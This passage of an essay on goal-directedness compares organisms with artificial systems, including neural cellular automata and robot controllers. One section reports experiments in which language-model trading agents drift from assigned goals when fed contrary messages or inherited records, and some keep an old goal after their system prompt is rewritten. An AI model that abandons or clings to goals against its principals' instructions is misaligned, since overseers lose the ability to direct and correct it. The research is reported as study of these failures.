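- autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints
- goal-directedness, in which it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival
- agency, in which it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen
- open-endedness, in which it can rebuild the norms and variables that define its future survival

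The toy cell with the faster enzyme has the first two but isn't an agent, because it waits until the membrane has shrunk. *E. coli* that prepares for maltose when it meets lactose would presumably qualify. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, although their norms have different origins. They aim this objection partly at the 2009 definition, which is unfair because that definition requires the norm to come from the system itself. They propose measurable signs of each property but call the list provisional.

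None of these replies explains why breaking down should be bad for the system. When a candle goes out, nothing seems to have gone badly for the flame. A cell maintains itself in a more elaborate way, but it isn't obvious why that would make its breakdown a harm. Barrett asks whether the theory restores real purpose to biology or only better explains the appearance of purpose. The theory does supply a standard that no observer invented, such as the toy cell's limit of 0.41, but closure alone doesn't establish that the standard matters to the cell.

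### One target set or any

Flint's definition allows any target set that a system reliably reaches, including the bottom of a bowl, whereas the self-maintenance criterion allows only the system's own continued organization. Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

Convergence and self-maintenance don't always occur together. The marble converges without maintaining itself, while the glider maintains itself but hardly converges, since most disturbances destroy it. Beer found that on random grids, gliders are typically most common after about 60 steps and then slowly die out, so the grid as a whole doesn't converge on gliders either.

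The self-maintenance criterion doesn't entirely remove the need for an observer to choose the target set. Beer counts a glider as the same individual from one step to the next if the new one lies wholly within the area that the old one could have affected. This rule is sensible, but Beer had to choose it. Biologists also have to choose a rule to decide whether a bacterium survives division.

Robust convergence is also part of the self-maintenance account. Barandiaran and Rama describe particular goals as temporary attractors, and they require goal-directed behaviour to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. These requirements are close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity, but Barandiaran and Rama add a reason to attribute the goal to the animal.

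Planarians show why self-maintenance can't replace convergence as a criterion for agency. One-headed and two-headed worms both feed, repair themselves and stay alive, so both maintain their own organization. Self-maintenance therefore doesn't determine how many heads a fragment should grow, but fragments of a two-headed worm reliably grow two.

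## The biological criteria applied to artificial systems

Four of the criteria that biologists and philosophers developed for organisms also apply to machines: Flint's robust convergence, Mayr's program, the selected effect and self-maintenance.

The simplest machine to test is a thermostat that controls the heating in a house. A neural cellular automaton is a simulated sheet of cells that grows into a picture and can repair it. A robot arm can learn to push a block to a marked spot. Its controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to earn more reward. A language-model agent is a neural network that predicts text and is connected to tools, such as software for buying shares, so that it can work through a long task step by step.

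| System | Converges despite disturbance | Follows a program | Selected for this effect | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and house | Yes, while the furnace can cope | Disputed | Only by its makers | No |
| Neural cellular automaton | Yes, most reliably after training on damage | Yes | Yes, by training | Disputed |
| Robot and block | Yes, for disturbances like those in training | Yes | Yes, but which effect is disputed | No |
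| Language-model agent | Depends on the model and the disturbance | Disputed | Not for its particular goal | Mostly no |

### Programs and past success

Mayr allowed that people can build a program into a machine, and a thermostat's dial holds a value before the heating starts. But if a dial and a temperature sensor count as a program, it's hard to say why the hook that holds a weight on a spring doesn't. The robot's network weights fit Mayr's description better, because they exist before the arm moves and guide it to an end point where it stops. Nobody wrote them line by line, but that doesn't rule them out as a program, since nobody wrote a salmon's genes either.

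Training also gives the robot something like a selected effect. Training keeps the changes that helped to move the block, so past success explains the arm's present movements. This explanation has the same form as one based on natural selection, although training involves no population of robots leaving offspring.

The effect that training selected is harder to identify. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated character on video game levels that always had a coin at the far right. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had both earned the reward, so the training history doesn't determine which was the function.

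A language-model agent usually gets its goal from instructions it receives after training. Its developers rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions, but probably never for a particular goal such as lowering one fund's carbon emissions. Selected-effects accounts have the same gap for two-headed planarians, whose body plan was not itself selected for.

### How a sheet of simulated cells grows and repairs a picture

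Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin introduced this kind of model, the neural cellular automaton, in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). Each cell holds several numbers and training finds the rule, whereas each cell in the Game of Life is on or off and Conway wrote the rule by hand.

1. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one gives its opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into signals between cells.
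2. At each step, a cell reads its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours. For each of the 16 quantities it computes the present value, the change from left to right and the change from top to bottom, which makes 48 numbers.
3. A small neural network turns these 48 numbers into 16 changes, and the cell adds them to its state. Every cell uses the same network, with about 8,000 weights.
4. About half the cells, chosen at random, skip each step, so the cells don't depend on a common clock.
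5. A cell resets to zero unless it or a neighbour is opaque enough, so the pattern can spread only from its edges.

Each cell i updates its state by the rule xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + f(Xᵢ(t)), where xᵢ is the cell's state, Xᵢ is the state of its neighbourhood and f is the network that all cells share. Training starts from a single opaque cell and runs the rule for 64 to 96 steps. The weights are then adjusted by gradient descent, the method used in Flint's square-root program, to reduce the difference between the result and a target picture, such as a lizard.

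The trained automata could grow a lizard but did not always maintain it. When the researchers let them keep running, some patterns died away and others spread without limit. These automata reached the target on time but then left it, so they had no stable target set. The researchers fixed this by starting many training runs from the end states of earlier ones, so that the rule had to preserve a finished pattern as well as grow one.

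The researchers then cut away half of a finished picture or a square from its middle. The automata varied in their response, and the lizard regrew well even though its training had not included damage. Erasing patches during training as well made regrowth much more reliable.

In the original design, each new picture needs its own trained rule. Hartl and colleagues instead kept one trained network fixed and added small corrections to its weights. The simplest correction is a rank-one change, which replaces a table of weights W with

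W + αuvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers and α is a single dial. In a network of the original size, the first table has 128 rows and 48 columns, or 6,144 weights, while u and v together have only 176 numbers. Every weight can change, but all the changes keep the same proportions as α varies. Turning the dials for height and width produced sizes that training had never covered. The researchers also trained about 25,000 corrections for different pictures and looked for the main ways in which they varied. Some of these controlled size, others controlled visual style, and others made the picture split symmetrically.

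These automata are very easy to retarget, partly because all the cells share one copy of the rule. Changing that copy affects the whole sheet, whereas changing the DNA of one cell in a grown tree does not affect the whole tree. Other researchers have redirected such automata by altering the states of cells without changing the rule, which is closer to what octanol does to a planarian.

Whether the automaton maintains itself depends on how one classifies the network. If the network is part of the physics of the lizard's world, like the rule of the Game of Life, then the lizard maintains itself as a glider does, through the interactions among its cells. But Hartl and colleagues treat the network as the counterpart of a cell's gene regulation, which a real cell has to build and repair from its own materials. On that reading the lizard does not maintain itself, because nothing on the grid makes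 or replaces the network's weights. The second reading seems better for a model of regeneration.

### Pushing language-model agents off course

Researchers have tested language-model agents much as Nagel would, by disturbing them to see whether they keep pursuing their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated stock portfolio to manage. They instructed each agent in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input) either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one goal. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch.

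The researchers measured what they call goal drift. For purchases, the score is the share of the budget the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in a disturbed run. Shares of 90% and 50% give a score of 0.4. The researchers ran each test with 20 random variations on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

With a plain prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt that described the assigned goal as the agent's only goal significantly reduced drift in every case. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness influenced it more than blunt demands did. This suggests that the effects selected by training were competing with the goal in the prompt.

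In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero for its purchases in all 240 runs, although after 64 steps (over 90,000 tokens, the text fragments a language model reads) it sometimes kept shares it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, but called this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

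If they are right, an agent's behavior has a little of the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and Rama find in habits. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so repeating an action makes the agent more likely to repeat it again. This also makes the system prompt a weak kind of program. The prompt is written in advance and states the goal, but it is only one piece of text among many, and the record of past actions can outweigh it.

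Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and changed the score. If G is the money in shares that fit the goal, M the money in shares that don't, and T the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5(G − M)/T

A fund with 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. This score measures the agent's current holdings, so an agent that corrects its mistakes returns to a score of zero. The older score added up purchases over the whole run, so early mistakes still counted after a full recovery.

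| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of messages against the goal | Only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably |
| Taking over after 30 steps from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-step temporary goal and 10 more steps | Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 steps |
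| Rewriting the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept the old goal; the other models tested adopted the new one |

The newer models' basin of attraction was much wider when they were disturbed by arguments than by an inherited record. Their incomplete recoveries resemble a plant stem that stays bent at its base while its tip points up. In the test with the temporary goal, most models invested each new budget correctly but didn't sell the wrong shares they already held.

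These results are limited, partly because most of the tests used only ten random variations. In the second test, every model continued from the record of the same drifted run, so an oddity in that run could have affected them all. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank insured patients first. Developers have since released newer models.

The last row of the table raises a problem for Flint's measures. Rewriting the system prompt is an attempt to retarget the agent, so a model that keeps its old goal is both resisting a perturbation and failing at retargetability. In another test, Menon and colleagues left the system prompt alone, put a request for the opposite goal in a user message, and counted obedience as a failure. Whether a change of goal is drift or successful retargeting therefore depends on who has the authority to ask for it, and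 we cannot determine that from the agent's behaviour alone.

### Whether agency requires learning

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in a review posted under Flint's essay that his definition leaves out what matters most about AI. In her view, an agent combines optimization with learning, so it can steer any world in a whole class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without the learning requirement, she said, bacteria would count as optimizing for infection and global warming as optimizing for higher temperatures, although these dangers need quite different remedies from dangerous AI. She added that Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent was a tree rather than an AI system.

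Flint can reply that trees show a system can deal with unfamiliar conditions without learning. In *The ground of optimization* he writes that no machine of the time could gather and use resources as flexibly as a tree across so many environments. A tree does this in soil and weather that its seed could not have contained information about, and no one has shown that it learns to do so.

Kosoy could answer that the tree's lineage did the learning, through natural selection. But a robot whose weights no longer change also did its learning earlier, so her definition has to specify when the learning must happen. If it must happen during the task, neither the robot nor the tree is an agent.

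Language-model agents complicate her formula in another way. Their weights usually stay fixed during a task, but they can pick up new patterns from the text they read, and Arike's results suggest that this ability also makes them drift from their goals. A shoot's sensitivities to light and gravity are fixed, so past bending can't make it start growing sideways. Learning lets a system cope with more environments, but it also adds a way to disturb the system. Kosoy is probably right that a theory of dangerous AI needs to include learning, but that doesn't make the tree a bad example of optimization.

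A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues published in 2025 makes part of her point precise. They proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning that its choices reveal how its surroundings respond to its actions. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 presses, to see the lamp light at most k times or to see it light more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is likelier. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the experimenter can infer from its choices alone that the lamp lights about 30% of the time.

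The proof makes several assumptions:

- The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's chance of success stays within a fixed margin of the best possible for every goal up to some length, including goals made of many steps.

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent becomes more competent. The guarantee does not hold for an agent that handles only goals one step ahead.

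This theorem is stronger than the good regulator theorem, because the model has to get the probabilities approximately right, whereas Conant and Ashby's "model" is only a rule for responding. But it doesn't apply to a thermostat or a planarian, because they pursue few goals. A trading agent that sees only part of the market doesn't strictly meet its assumptions either. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store the model in a separate part, and it doesn't limit where the knowledge came from. An agent could have inherited it, as *E. coli* inherits its expectation that maltose will follow lactose.

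### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It mainly criticizes a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimizes for that outcome. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

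Some of their objections concern special cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that definitions can be revised to handle such cases. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, although whether this covers the black hole depends on how one models the mouse's choices.

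In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities, separately from how capable they are. They tested each model on the parts of a task, calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Most models fell short, so a model that does poorly on the whole task may still have the skills for it.

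Deciding how specifically to describe a goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or only its protein, and it might want it now or later. Each added detail defines a different goal that fits the same behaviour, just as a heating system could be keeping either the house or the thermostat warm. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which internal states represent which goal.

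The trading experiments had this problem. Menon and colleagues found that agents often seemed to accept the profit goal but kept some of the wrong shares. GPT-5 mini stopped drifting when the prompt explicitly included shares already held in the whole budget. Its earlier score may have reflected a different interpretation of the goal rather than a weaker pursuit of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each choose a route by guessing what the other will do. Each mouse's best choice then depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to complete. This difficulty doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, since the orbits of many stars around one another are also hard to calculate, yet the stars still follow definite paths.

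Their conclusion seems right if it means that no experiment can find a system's one true goal unless someone first lists the candidates. It is too strong if it means that the results depend on opinion, because once researchers have specified a goal, a score and a set of disturbances, anyone can repeat the test and find that one agent returns to the goal and another doesn't.

### Where the comparison fails

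Artificial systems are usually much easier to retarget than organisms. People can reset a thermostat with a dial, a robot with new coordinates and a language-model agent with a sentence, although Menon's test shows that the sentence doesn't always work. Unlike most organisms, the bacterium whose resting activity shifts with the amount of one enzyme is nearly as easy to retarget. People design machines to serve changing purposes, but an animal would soon die if every passing signal could change the temperature it defends.

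Artificial systems also don't build themselves. Engineers make the chips, other people supply the electricity, and training sets the weights before the system is deployed. A tree builds its tissue from the carbon it captures, but the profit a trading agent makes doesn't become part of the agent.

Organisms and machines therefore face different kinds of damage. Flint's example is a self-driving car, which can cope if someone moves it along the road but not if someone scrambles its memory. Felling a tree damages the thing that does the growing, whereas the trading experiments changed what the agents read and left the network intact, so they correspond to moving the car.

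Damaging a network is the closer equivalent. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the connections in an image-recognition network without losing accuracy, but they had to retrain the remaining connections. That repair came from a process outside the network, whereas a felled hazel grows new trunks from its own buds and stored starch.
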